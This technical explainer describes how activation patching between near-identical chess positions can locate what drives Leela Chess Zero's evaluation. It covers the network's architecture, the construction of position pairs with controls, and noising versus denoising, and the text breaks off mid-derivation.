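# Activation patching between near-identical chess positions in Leela Chess Zero: locating what drives its evaluation

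## How Leela's network evaluates a position, and why probing it is not enough

Leela Chess Zero, usually shortened to Leela or Lc0, is an open-source chess engine built around a neural network. Volunteers develop it, and it is modeled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each legal move. It also outputs the probabilities that the side to move will win, draw or lose, which are its evaluation of the position.

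Activation patching is a way to find which parts of a network drive an output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, lets that run continue and measures how the output changes. In work on Leela, the two inputs are a position pair, meaning two chess positions that differ in one small way, such as a missing pawn. Since the rest of the board is the same, any effect of the copied state comes from that difference.

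In a game, Leela combines the network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and runs the network on the positions it reaches. Patching research leaves out the search and studies a single pass of the network over a single position. One pass is enough for strong chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, point to a bot on the chess site Lichess that used only the move probabilities of a slightly smaller Leela network and reached ratings above 2600. They themselves studied a network named T82, which most later patching work also uses. A newer network, BT4, is stronger and tops Lc0's *Best Networks*, the project's download list, which still offers T82.

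The network learns both outputs from games that Leela played against itself using tree search (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). It learns to match the share of the search spent on each move and to predict the final result. Its evaluation is therefore a forecast of how a game between strong engines would end.

### From the board to 64 vectors

T82's input starts with 12 planes, each an 8 × 8 grid for one type of piece belonging to one player, with a 1 on every square where such a piece stands and a 0 elsewhere. A few more planes hold castling rights and similar information. The encoding labels pieces as the mover's or the opponent's instead of white or black, and rotates the board so that the mover's side is always in the same place. The released network also takes the seven preceding positions, but Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned their copy to work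 without them.

T82 is a transformer, like today's language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of words or fragments of words. For each square, it joins the entries from the planes with a fixed code of 64 zeros and ones that marks the squares some piece could reach from there in one move. A linear map turns the result into a vector of 768 numbers. The 64 vectors passing through the layers make up the residual stream.

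Before the first layer, the vector for e4 contains no information about the pieces on other squares. If a pawn is removed from h6, only the vector for h6 changes initially, so any later difference on another square must come from h6. Patching uses this to trace a change through the network.

### Fifteen layers

The vectors pass through 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between squares, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each square's vector separately. Each attention step has 24 heads that work in parallel, so T82 has 360 heads. L12H12 means head 12 of layer 12.

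For each pair of squares, a head computes a score for how much square *i* should receive from square *j*:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{ij}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are short vectors that the head derives from the two squares' vectors with learned matrices, and $d$ is their length, 32 in T82. A softmax converts the scores for square *i* into positive weights over all 64 squares that sum to one. Square *i* then receives the weighted sum of what those squares send, so information can cross the board in a single layer. In Leela's older convolutional networks, each square exchanged information only with its neighbours, and a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to affect a1, according to Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024).

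The term $b_{ij}$ is particular to Leela and its relatives. It is produced by a module that Lc0's developers call smolgen, known in later papers as geometric attention bias. The module compresses each square's vector to 32 numbers, joins these into a list of 2,048, and reduces that list to 256. From these 256 numbers it generates 4,096 biases for each head, one for every ordered pair of squares. (Lc0 gives these sizes as typical, but they vary with the model.) The module is meant to make the strength of the connections between squares depend on the position. When locked pawns close a position, for instance, distant squares should affect each other less.

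*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares the bias with the query-key product $q_i \cdot k_j$ in Maia-3, a network of the same design that predicts human moves. For a given square and head, the average correlation between two different positions was 0.770 for the bias and 0.230 for the query-key product. The bias thus mostly supplies the geometry of the board, while the query-key product varies with the position.

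Smolgen makes a patch harder to interpret because its attention bias depends on all 64 squares at once. Patching a new vector into one square can therefore change the attention between two other squares in the next layer. Jenner and colleagues worked with the combined attention weights and did not try to separate smolgen's bias from the ordinary query-key scores.

Normalisation is the other unusual feature. With $x$ for a square's vector, one layer computes

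$$x' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha x + \mathrm{Attention}(x)), \qquad x'' = \mathrm{LN}(\alpha x' + \mathrm{FeedForward}(x'))$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant and LN, layer normalisation, rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard mean and spread. Most modern transformers normalise only the copy of the vector that enters each step, and the residual stream stays a running sum of everything the layers have added. T82 normalises the stream itself, twice per layer. A large contribution from one head therefore shrinks everything else in the same vector, and nobody can split the final vector into a plain sum of contributions by layer. Methods that rely on such a sum need adapting. Patching does not, because it replaces a vector and lets the later normalisations run as usual.

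### Two heads on one body

After layer 14, the same 64 vectors go to two small output networks, which are also called heads but are unrelated to attention heads.

The policy head gives each legal move its probability. It computes two new vectors for every square, one for the square's role as the start of a move and one for its role as the target square, on which a move lands. The score of a move from square *s* to square *t* is the product of the two:

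$$\mathrm{score}(s \to t) = S(x_s) \cdot T(x_t)$$

The head then discards illegal moves and applies a softmax. Information about a knight move to g6 can affect that move's score only if it has reached the knight's square or g6 by the end of layer 14. Information on other squares can change the move's probability only through the scores of other legal moves.

The value head has no such restriction. In T82 it compresses each square's vector from 768 numbers to 32 with one linear map that all squares share. It joins the 64 results into a single vector of 2,048 numbers, and a small network turns this into three logits, the raw scores for win, draw and loss. A softmax makes them probabilities:

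$$p_{\text{win}} = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{win}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{win}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{draw}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{loss}}}}$$

lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps*, a page of documentation for a software library, prints the components of a Leela transformer with T82's dimensions, and its value head has the same sequence: compress, join, two dense layers, softmax.

The value head joins the squares' vectors end to end, so it has separate weights for each square. The same vector can strongly affect the evaluation on g1 and have no effect on a5. Information relevant to the evaluation may be on any square or spread over many, even far from the pieces concerned, and the architecture doesn't indicate where to look. In layer 12 of BT4, Lc0's developers noticed that about half the attention heads attend to b2, b4 and a3 for no visible chess reason, and they suggested that these squares might store information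 about the whole board.

### What changes in BT4

| | T82 | BT4 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 109 million | 191 million |
| Layers | 15 | 15 |
| Numbers per square | 768 | 1,024 |
| Attention heads per layer | 24 | 32 |
| Feed-forward width | 1,024 | 1,536 |
| Pieces that a square's vector can reflect before layer 0 | those on that square | those on the whole board |

The last row matters most for patching. Lc0's developers saw that the first attention layer in their earlier transformers did little, so they gave every square information about the whole board from the start. BT3 and BT4 flatten the 12 piece planes into one list of 768 entries, apply a linear map to it for each square and attach the result to that square's input. Removing a pawn from h6 can therefore change all 64 vectors before layer 0 in BT4, whereas in T82 the difference starts on one square.

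Published accounts of BT4's value head conflict. Monroe and colleagues write that their networks average the 64 vectors and compute the evaluation from the mean. One of those networks, Leela-CF, has BT4's dimensions. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026), which fine-tunes a released BT4 network, matches the two and also describes an averaging head. But *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a related network, CF-240M, whose head joins the squares' vectors end to end, as T82's does. Code that rebuilds BT4 to run its released weights also joins them, compressing each square to 128 numbers and combining these into a vector of 8,192, with no averaging step. The description of Leela-CF also differs from Lc0's account of smolgen, because it has smolgen average over squares too. The released BT4 therefore probably joins the squares.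 The shape of the weights in any particular file can show which design it uses, because an averaging head has no separate weights for separate squares.

The difference would change what a patch can show. With averaging, the value head receives only

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{s=1}^{64} x_s$$

If the head averages the 64 square vectors, swapping one square's vector after the last layer moves the mean by a sixty-fourth of the difference between the two vectors, and the same difference has the same effect on a1 as on g8. A square's location could then affect the evaluation only if earlier layers had encoded it in the vectors. If the head joins the vectors instead, it applies separate weights to each square, so a map of patching effects over the board partly reflects those weights.

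### Material, threats and king safety

Chess players explain an evaluation by pointing to features of the position, such as material, threats and king safety. Material compares the total value of each side's pieces, conventionally counted as 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A threat is a move that will gain something unless the opponent responds, usually the capture of an undefended piece or one worth more than its attacker. King safety is how well the king is protected from attack. It suffers when the pawns in front of the king are gone or when enemy pieces attack the squares around it.

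Stockfish, Leela's main rival among engines, used to score all of these explicitly. Its classical evaluation added up piece values, gave bonuses for attacks on weak or more valuable pieces, and deducted points for poor pawn cover around the king, attackers near it, and safe checks available to the opponent. Experts wrote these terms by hand and tuned them through test games. The developers removed the classical evaluation in August 2023, when it was about 250 rating points weaker than the neural network that had replaced it, according to the Stockfish wiki as quoted in a Lichess forum post titled *SF wiki exploration*. The old terms are still useful as definitions because a program can compute them for any position.

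Leela's network has no separate terms for material or king safety, and its training never labels them. Its value head outputs only three probabilities, for a win, a draw and a loss, which combine every consideration. Monroe and Chalmers give an example from CF-240M. Black, to move, can push a pawn to b4 and trap the white rook on b3. The network gives Black a 40.3% chance of winning and a 54.1% chance of a draw. Removing White's pawn on b2 leaves Black a pawn better off but stops the trap from working, and the figures become 17.1% and 77.7%. The two changes affect Black's chances in opposite directions, and the output shows only their net effect. It also doesn't show where the network represents material or the threat to the rook.

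### Presence and use

The older way to look for a concept inside a network is to train a probe, a small classifier or regression that reads a property of the position from the activations. A linear probe has the form

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + c$$

where $x$ is a set of activations and $\hat{y}$ the estimate of, say, a king-safety score. A researcher labels many positions, fits $w$ and $c$ on some of them and tests the probe on the rest. The best-known chess example is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), in which McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to identify concepts that AlphaZero had learned and studied how it acquired them during training. That work made human chess concepts something to look for in a network's activations.

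An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but sometimes this reveals little about what the network computes. The material balance is a linear function of T82's input, since it equals the sum of the mover's piece planes minus the sum of the opponent's, with each plane weighted by its piece's value. A linear probe with access to all 64 squares could therefore recover it exactly before the network had computed anything. A probe can also be accurate because it detects a correlated feature. Kings tend to be safer once the queens are off the board, so a probe for king safety may get part of its accuracy from the number of queens.

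Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the 3rd move of the best line would land, counting both players' moves, and it reached 92% accuracy on T82. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, and it reached 15%. The difference shows that training had made the information available. But the probe used activations from the body that the policy and value heads share, so its accuracy doesn't show which head, if either, used the information.

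A probe can find information that T82's value head doesn't use. The head's linear map takes 768 numbers per square to 32, so at least 736 of the 768 dimensions have no effect on its output. A probe on the vectors after layer 14 could read king safety perfectly from those dimensions, yet erasing that information from them would not change the evaluation. It is harder to tell whether the evaluation uses information found in earlier layers, because later layers may still move it into dimensions that affect the value head's output.

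Attention patterns require the same caution. Monroe and Chalmers found a head in CF-240M that attends about equally to all the opponent's pieces, and suggest it may estimate the material balance. The pattern is consistent with that, but they did not test whether the evaluation depends on the head.

Information can even affect an output without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues passed the vectors from each layer of T82 through the policy head to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 tactical puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output. Probes could still read the later moves of the winning line from the activations, and patching showed that these activations still affected the winning move's probability. The value head, run separately on the positions after the winning move and after the network's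 final choice, gave the winning move better chances in 97.0% of the cases. Findings about the move output may therefore not hold for the evaluation.

To show that the evaluation uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change the activations that carry it and check whether the win, draw and loss probabilities change. Activation patching replaces those activations with ones the network produced on another position, so what the test can reveal depends on how the two positions differ.

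## Building pairs of positions that differ in one piece or square

Copying an attention head's activations from one position's run into the other's does nothing if the activations are identical, however much the head contributes to the evaluation. Suppose a head computes the material balance. If the two positions differ only in which square a bishop stands on, the balance is the same in both, so patching this head has no effect. Patching it could have an effect only in a pair with different material. A patching effect of zero therefore means that the component doesn't carry the difference between these two positions, though the network may still rely on it.

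A pair can also differ in too many ways. Two positions from different games produce different activations almost everywhere, so a patch between them transfers piece placement, pawn structure and much else at once. To study look-ahead, the network's use of future moves, Jenner and colleagues looked for small edits that change the best move for reasons that simple rules of thumb would miss.

Some small edits to the board change the network's input on every square. T82 encodes castling rights as planes with the same value on all 64 squares, so moving a rook that could still castle changes every square's vector before layer 0. Changing whose turn it is has the same effect, because the encoding rotates the board and swaps the mover's planes with the opponent's. Both positions need the same side to move and the same castling rights for the difference to start on only one or two squares.

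### An automatic search for pairs

Jenner and colleagues started from about 900,000 tactical puzzles on Lichess, each with a single winning move and a recorded principal variation. To pick out the hard ones, they used a second, weaker Leela network called Little Demon 2. It is a convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, compared with T82's 109 million. They dropped a puzzle if the weak network assigned more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves, or if T82 assigned less than 50% to any of them. They also required the weak network to assign at least 50% to the opponent's first reply, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

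For each puzzle, their program builds candidate corrupted positions by making one change at a time. It can

- add a pawn of either colour on an empty square,
- remove any pawn, or
- move any piece other than a pawn to any empty square, even one it couldn't reach in a legal move.

The program discards illegal positions, such as those where the side not to move is in check. A typical position yields a few hundred candidates. The researchers left out other small edits, such as adding a knight or shifting a pawn, to keep the search manageable, and they almost always found a suitable pair without them.

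Four steps then reduce the candidates to one:

1. T82's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%. If the move is still good, there is no reason to expect a patch to have any effect.
2. The weak network's log odds for that move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, may fall by at most 0.2. A larger fall often has an obvious cause, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the target square.
3. T82's win probability minus its loss probability may rise by at most 0.1. A larger rise often means that the edit has made some other move extremely good, for instance by putting the opponent's queen where the player can capture it.
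4. Of the candidates that are left, the program keeps the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least.

The last step measures change by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With $P$ and $Q$ for the weak network's move probabilities on the clean and corrupted positions, and $A$ for their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_m P(m)\ln\frac{P(m)}{A(m)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_m Q(m)\ln\frac{Q(m)}{A(m)}$$

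where the sums run over moves $m$. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.

The cutoffs require T82 to start at 50% or more and end below 10%, a fall of at least 2.2 in log odds. The weak network must start at 10% or less, and if it starts at 10%, it can fall only to about 8.3%. The edit must therefore affect T82 strongly and barely affect a network that plays by simpler patterns. In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and a rook mates on h4. The corrupted position differs from the clean one on h6, which is on the same file as the mating rook.

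Jenner and colleagues set the filters by looking at examples and call the exact cutoffs somewhat arbitrary. They did not adjust the cutoffs to improve any patching result.

### Changed moves and changed evaluations

These filters select pairs in which the best move changes, but they don't require the evaluation to change. The limit on the value output rejects a candidate if the player's prospects improve by more than 0.1, but not if they stay the same or fall, however far. A pair with different best moves and equal winning chances could therefore pass every filter, and it would be useless for studying the value head.

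Most of the pairs probably differ in evaluation. A Lichess puzzle has only one move that keeps the advantage, so an edit that spoils this move usually leaves the player without a win. This may be why Jenner and colleagues still found clear effects when they repeated their experiments with win log odds as the measure. But the selection doesn't control the size of the change in evaluation, which can vary widely between pairs.

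Sandmann and colleagues use the same procedure on T82 but describe the value filter differently. By their description, win probability minus loss probability must fall by more than 0.1, so the evaluation changes in every pair. They then measure the move output. They also discard candidates whose divergence in the weak network's move probabilities exceeds 0.2, and pick the one with the smallest divergence. T82 solves 23,601 puzzles in their set, and 20,670 of these (87.6%) gave at least one valid pair.

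The researchers then excluded many of those pairs. They wanted to compare patches on the changed square with patches on the target squares of the winning line, so they removed puzzles in which these squares coincide. They also removed puzzles in which a later move lands on the first move's target square, which left 12,080 solved puzzles. An experiment on the evaluation needs a similar rule. If the edit is on g2, a patch on g2 has an effect in the early layers because the two inputs differ there, so that effect doesn't show where the network later uses the information.

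To study positions with two good moves, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used different filters and collected 609 puzzles in which T82 gives each of two lines a probability of about one half. The corrupted positions had to be compatible with both lines. Cruz could then patch a square belonging to one line and see whether the other line's first move became more likely. This test again measures the effect on the move output.

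### Positions without a history

The released T82 network takes 112 input planes, and Sandmann and colleagues count 91 that describe the seven earlier boards. A corrupted position never occurred in a game, so it has no earlier boards to fill those planes, and writing a believable history for each of several hundred candidates would be difficult.

Jenner and colleagues tried filling the history with zeros, repeating the current board in every slot, and generating a valid but meaningless sequence of positions. In most cases the choice barely affected T82's output, but in some it changed the output a lot, and they could not explain why. In those positions, a patching effect might come from the history rather than the edit.

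They therefore trained the network further, until it behaved the same with or without a history, and gave this version only the current board. It solved the puzzles as well as the original network did and played evenly against it. Some attention heads that the researchers had interpreted before the extra training seemed to do the same job afterwards, although the researchers call this evidence anecdotal. Cruz used the same fine-tuned network.

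Sandmann and colleagues kept the released network. Lichess takes its puzzles from real games, so they replayed each game to recover the true history of the clean position, then gave the corrupted position the same history. This input is slightly unnatural because no legal move leads from the last board in the history to the edited one. As a check, they repeated the experiments with the current board copied into every history slot, as Leela does when it receives a position without a history, and again with the fine-tuned network. The overall pattern of results was the same in all three versions.

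For material, the choice of history matters more than that agreement suggests. If the corrupted position uses the clean history, a pawn missing from the current board still stands on the seven earlier ones, and the vector for its square still contains information about it. Filling all eight slots with the current board removes the pawn from every one. Repeating the board or using the fine-tuned network therefore gives a cleaner test of what a missing pawn does. The published comparisons rest on playing strength, puzzle solving and the move output, so before patching the evaluation, it would be worth checking that the fine-tuned network gives the same win, draw and loss probabilities as the released one on the positions concerned.

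### One position, three concepts

To study material, threats or king safety, a researcher needs pairs of positions that differ in that respect. The position below is an invented example that no published experiment has used. White is to move, and neither side can castle. Capital letters are White's pieces, and N is a knight.

```
8  . . q . . r k .
7  p p p . . p p p
6  . . . . . . . .
5  . . . n . . . .
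4  . . . . . . . .
3  . . . . . . . .
2  P P P . . P P P
1  . N Q . R . K .
   a b c d e f g h
```

The position's FEN, the standard one-line notation for chess positions, is `2q2rk1/ppp2ppp/8/3n4/8/8/PPP2PPP/1NQ1R1K1 w - - 0 1`. Each side has a queen, a rook, a knight and six pawns, and neither can capture anything.

The three types of edit used by Jenner and colleagues would give 434 candidates here before the legality check: 70 with a pawn added, 12 with a pawn removed and 352 with a piece moved. About four fifths of the candidates leave material unchanged, so this set suits a search for subtle tactical differences better than a study of material.

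**Material.** Removing White's pawn on b2 leaves White a pawn down and changes little else. No capture becomes possible for either side, and the white knight on b1 still guards a3 and c3, the two squares the pawn had guarded. In T82, the difference starts only in the vector for b2.

The edit still has side effects. It isolates the pawns on a2 and c2, which now have no white pawn on a neighbouring file, and lets the queen on c1 move to b2 or a3. Removing Black's pawn on b7 instead gives a second pair that helps separate these effects from material. White is then a pawn up, so a component that carries the material balance should push the evaluation the other way, while one that responds only to the white queen's new diagonal should have no effect.

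Moving White's rook from e1 to d1 creates a threat while keeping material equal. The rook now attacks Black's undefended knight on d5, so White can capture it without losing anything in return. The difference between the two positions starts on e1 and d1.

The side to move affects what this pair tests. If it is White's turn in both positions, White can capture the knight immediately, and the evaluation should rise by roughly the value of a knight. If it is Black's turn, Black can retreat the knight or defend it with the c-pawn, and the change should be much smaller. Having Black to move is closer to a threat in the ordinary sense, because the stronger signal with White to move mixes the threat with the win of material one move later.

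The rook also gives up one open file for another. On e1 it has nine legal moves, and on d1 six. To remove the effects of the rook's new location, build a control pair in which Black's c-pawn stands on c6 instead of c7 in both positions. The rook moves from e1 to d1 as before and has the same nine and six moves, but the pawn now defends the knight, and taking it would lose a rook for a knight. With $v$ for whatever measure of the evaluation the experiment uses, the part due to the threat is

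$$\big[v(\text{Rd1}, \text{c7}) - v(\text{Re1}, \text{c7})\big] - \big[v(\text{Rd1}, \text{c6}) - v(\text{Re1}, \text{c6})\big]$$

where Rd1 and Re1 give the rook's square and c7 and c6 the pawn's. The subtraction is only approximate, since the pawn's location may affect how useful the d-file is to White.

Jenner and colleagues' filters would reject the main threat pair. If the position with the rook on d1 is the clean one, the best move is to capture the knight. With the rook back on e1, that capture is illegal, so its probability drops to zero in both networks. The pair therefore passes the test on T82's move but fails the test on the weak network's move. The material pair would probably fail earlier, because losing a distant pawn seldom turns the best move into a bad one. Both failures follow from the filters' purpose, which is to remove differences that a weak network would notice, such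 as material and hanging pieces.

Removing the g2 pawn in front of White's king makes the king less safe. Black's queen can now give check on g4 or move to h3, where the pawn would have captured it. But White has also lost a pawn, so if the evaluation drops, the lost material may explain part or all of the drop.

The b2 pair supplies the control. The pawns on b2 and g2 occupy mirror-image squares, and removing either one costs White a pawn, half-opens a file and isolates two pawns. Subtracting one effect from the other gives

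$$\big[v(\text{clean}) - v(\text{no g2})\big] - \big[v(\text{clean}) - v(\text{no b2})\big] = v(\text{no b2}) - v(\text{no g2})$$

The clean position cancels out, leaving a comparison between two positions with equal material, one missing the b-pawn and the other the g-pawn. A researcher can therefore also patch directly between these two. A component that tracks only the number of pawns would have the same activations in both runs, so swapping it would have no effect. However, this pair differs on two squares instead of one.

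The cancellation isn't exact for individual patches. A researcher could patch a head with activations from the position without g2, and then with activations from the position without b2. The difference between the two effects need not equal the effect of patching between the two edited positions, because the network is nonlinear and each patch runs in a different context. Computing the difference both ways would show whether the conclusion depends on the method.

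*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison in language models. It patches a group of attention heads with activations from a prompt that follows the right rule. As controls, it patches the same heads at the same token positions from a prompt with the same rule but unrelated words, and it patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads. It credits the group only if the matched prompt has a larger effect than both controls. In the chess example, the position without b2 is the control, so a patch from the position without g2 counts as evidence about king safety only to the extent that its effect is larger than the control's.

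### What else each edit changes

| Edit | Intended change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove White's b2 pawn | White is a pawn down | a2 and c2 become isolated; the b-file is half-open; White's queen gains two moves |
| Move White's rook from e1 to d1 | The rook attacks an undefended knight | The rook leaves the e-file for the d-file and has three fewer moves; the queen has one fewer; the best move becomes the capture on d5 |
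| The same rook move with Black's c-pawn on c6 | None; this is the control | The same changes in files and mobility, but the capture loses material |
| Remove White's g2 pawn | The king loses shelter | White is a pawn down; f2 and h2 become isolated; the g-file is half-open; the king gains a flight square on g2 |

In the clean position of the king-safety pair, White's own pawns confine the king to the back rank, where a rook or queen might mate it. Removing the g-pawn gives the king a flight square but also exposes it from the front. These two effects change the king's safety in opposite directions, and the b2 control cancels neither. Starting with White's h-pawn on h3 would reduce this problem, because the king would already have a flight square on h2.

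The pair also tests only one part of king safety, the pawn shelter, because removing the g-pawn leaves Black's pieces where they were. Testing the effect of attackers requires another pair, in which a black piece moves closer to the king without changing the material. The control for that pair is a similar move away from the king.

Edits near the king can change the best move too. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a position where White can mate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture with check on g7. The researchers traced the low probability to the weight the network put on defensive considerations around a pawn on g2. They scaled learned features inside the network instead of patching between two positions, and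 they measured the move output, not the evaluation. Their finding is still a reason to record how both outputs change in every pair. If removing a shelter pawn also changes the best move, a patch may alter the evaluation by transferring information about that move rather than about the king.

The same pairs work in BT4, though an early patch on the edited square doesn't capture the whole difference there as it does in T82, because BT4's squares receive information about the whole board from the start.

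One position is not enough, since its b-pawn may matter for reasons specific to that position. The terms of Stockfish's old evaluation could help build many concept pairs. Sandmann and colleagues compute these terms with Stockfish 8, released in 2016, to see which concepts T82's moves favour. A program could generate every small edit of a position, as Jenner and colleagues do, and keep those that change the chosen term a lot and the others little. This could work well for threats, because moving a piece leaves material unchanged. It can't fully work for the pawns in front of the king, because every edit that removes one also changes the material term. Each such pair still needs a matched control with a pawn missing elsewhere.

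## Swapping the activations: the procedure and what each direction shows

A full patching experiment makes many swaps, one at a time, to find which parts of the network carry the difference between two positions. The procedure is the same for the value output and the move output, except for the number recorded at the end.

### The algorithm

Let $x_{\ell,s}$ be the vector that square $s$ carries after layer $\ell$. Let $v$ be a number computed from the value head's output, such as the win log odds. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run:

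1. Run the network on the corrupted position and store every square's vector after every layer.
2. Run it on the clean position and record $v$.
3. Start the clean run again. After layer $\ell$, replace the vector of square $s$ with the stored one and leave the other 63 alone.
4. Let the remaining layers and the value head run as usual, and record $v$ again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer and square.

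With 15 layers and 64 squares, T82 needs 960 patched runs per pair. Denoising exchanges the two positions, copying clean activations into the corrupted run, and takes another 960. The patching effects in the two directions are

$$N_{\ell,s} = v(\text{clean}) - v(\text{clean} \mid x_{\ell,s} \leftarrow x_{\ell,s}^{\text{corr}})$$

$$D_{\ell,s} = v(\text{corr} \mid x_{\ell,s} \leftarrow x_{\ell,s}^{\text{clean}}) - v(\text{corr})$$

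where $N$ stands for noising, $D$ for denoising, and the arrow for the replacement. With these signs, a patch that transfers the whole difference between the positions has the effect $v(\text{clean}) - v(\text{corr})$ in either direction, and a patch that transfers none of it has an effect of zero. Suppose the win log odds are 1.0 on the clean position and 0.2 on the corrupted one. A noising patch that leaves them at 0.6 has an effect of 0.4, half of the gap.

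Each patch takes little compute because only the layers after it need to run again. A patch after layer 10 requires rerunning only the last four layers, and the average over all patches is seven. For the roughly 22,500 puzzles that Jenner and colleagues used, 960 patches per puzzle comes to about 21.6 million patched runs. Each of their experiments took at most a few hours on a fast graphics processor.

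Jenner and colleagues converted the released T82 file to PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, and made the swaps with the tool nnsight. In lczerolens's list of components, the vectors after layer 4 are the output of `encoder4/ln2`, the second normalisation in that layer. The exact weights matter for repeating a result because the Leela project publishes many versions of each network from different points in training. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post explaining Jenner and colleagues' paper, identifies their version as `768x15x24h-t82-swa-5230000`.

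### Checks with a known answer

Some patches have a known result, so they can reveal mistakes in the code. Copying a clean vector into the clean run must change nothing. Replacing the clean vectors for all 64 squares with the corrupted ones after any layer must reproduce the corrupted output, apart from rounding errors, because the later layers and the value head receive only these vectors. If the output differs, the code may have swapped only part of the state, such as the feed-forward output without the rest of the vector.

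T82 embeds each square separately, which allows a stricter check before layer 0. Swapping only the changed squares there (one if the edit removes a pawn, two if it moves a piece) must also reproduce the corrupted output. If this check fails while the 64-square check succeeds, the two inputs differ in something other than the pieces. Monroe and colleagues list the values that Leela's input format copies to every square, which include castling rights, the colour to move, markers for repeated positions, and the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move. A program that removes a pawn and also resets that count would change all 64 vectors.

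BT4 should fail the stricter check, because its embedding gives every square information about the whole board. Lc0 added a feed-forward step after the embedding so that the network could use that information. The gap between the patched output and the corrupted output shows how much the 63 unswapped vectors contribute. To find how the difference enters BT4, a researcher could separately swap the two parts of the embedding's input: the entries for the piece on the edited square, and the whole-board information on all squares. Swapping both together must reproduce the corrupted output.

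### What to swap

The unit of a patch determines what the experiment can locate.

| Unit | Patches per pair and direction in T82 | What it can locate |
|---|---|---|
| One square's vector after a layer | 960 | The square that carries the difference at that depth |
| Two squares' vectors after the same layer | 30,240 | Squares that can stand in for each other |
| One head's output on all squares | 360 | The head that moves the difference |
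| One head's output on one square | 23,040 | The square to which the head moves it |
| One feed-forward output on one square | 960 | The place where the network transforms information already on that square |

Patching a square's vector replaces everything that has accumulated on the square up to that layer. Patching a head's output replaces only what that head adds. Information already on the receiving square stays, so swapping all 24 heads of a layer doesn't reproduce the corrupted output. A head's output can differ between the two runs because the head attends to different squares or because the squares it attends to send different information. Keeping the clean attention weights and swapping only what the squares send would separate these two causes.

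Ablation, a related method, overwrites activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. It tests everything a component carries, whereas patching tests only what differs between the two positions. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but keeps the language and sentence type the same. In chess, zeroing the vector on g1 would erase White's king along with any information about its safety. Patching g1 from the position without the g2 pawn keeps the king and changes only what the missing pawn altered there.

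Units can also be smaller than a square's vector. Lin and colleagues split BT4's attention and feed-forward steps into thousands of learned features, few of which are active on any one square. They change a feature on one square by

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, w$$

where $h$ is the square's vector, $a$ is how active the feature is, $w$ is the direction it adds to the vector, and $\alpha$ is a chosen factor. They use $\alpha = -1$, which subtracts the feature's whole contribution, so the intervention is an ablation. They then measure the change in a move's probability and the relative change in later features.

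Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching whole residual-stream vectors first and moving to smaller units only where that has an effect. During exploration, a researcher patches one component at a time across the network. Once there is a finished hypothesis, the researcher confirms it by noising everything outside the proposed set of components and checking that the behaviour survives. For example, to test a claim that five heads carry the effect of a missing pawn on the evaluation, a researcher would noise the other 355 heads and every feed-forward step, and check whether $v$ stays near its clean value.

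### Noising and denoising can disagree

Suppose White's rook attacks an undefended black knight on d5 in the clean position but not in the corrupted one. Suppose also that the network stores this threat on two squares, as $a$ and $b$, with $a = b = 1$ in the clean run and $a = b = 0$ in the corrupted run. The effect of patching $a$ alone depends on how the later layers combine the two numbers:

| Evaluation | Clean | Corrupted | Noising $a$ | Denoising $a$ |
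|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v = \max(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 | $v = 1$, effect 0 | $v = 1$, effect 1 |
| $v = \min(a,b)$ | 1 | 0 | $v = 0$, effect 1 | $v = 0$, effect 0 |
| $v = (a+b)/2$ | 1 | 0 | $v = 0.5$, effect 0.5 | $v = 0.5$, effect 0.5 |

With the maximum, one copy of the threat is enough. Noising $a$ has no effect because $b$ still carries the threat, while denoising $a$ restores the full evaluation. With the minimum, both numbers must carry the threat, so noising either one removes the whole effect and denoising only one has no effect. An evaluation could behave like the minimum if it treated White's king as in danger only when the g-file is open and Black's queen can also reach h3.

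Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether they are sufficient to restore it. Each copy is sufficient but not necessary under the maximum rule, and necessary but not sufficient under the minimum rule. A square may therefore matter even if noising it has no effect, since another square may hold the same information or later components may compensate. It may also matter if denoising it has no effect, since the behaviour may return only when another square is restored too.

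For whole square vectors, an exact equation links the two directions. Let $S$ be any set of squares and $\bar{S}$ all the others. Noising $S$ after layer $\ell$ puts corrupted vectors on $S$ and leaves clean ones on $\bar{S}$. Denoising $\bar{S}$ after the same layer produces the same 64 vectors, so

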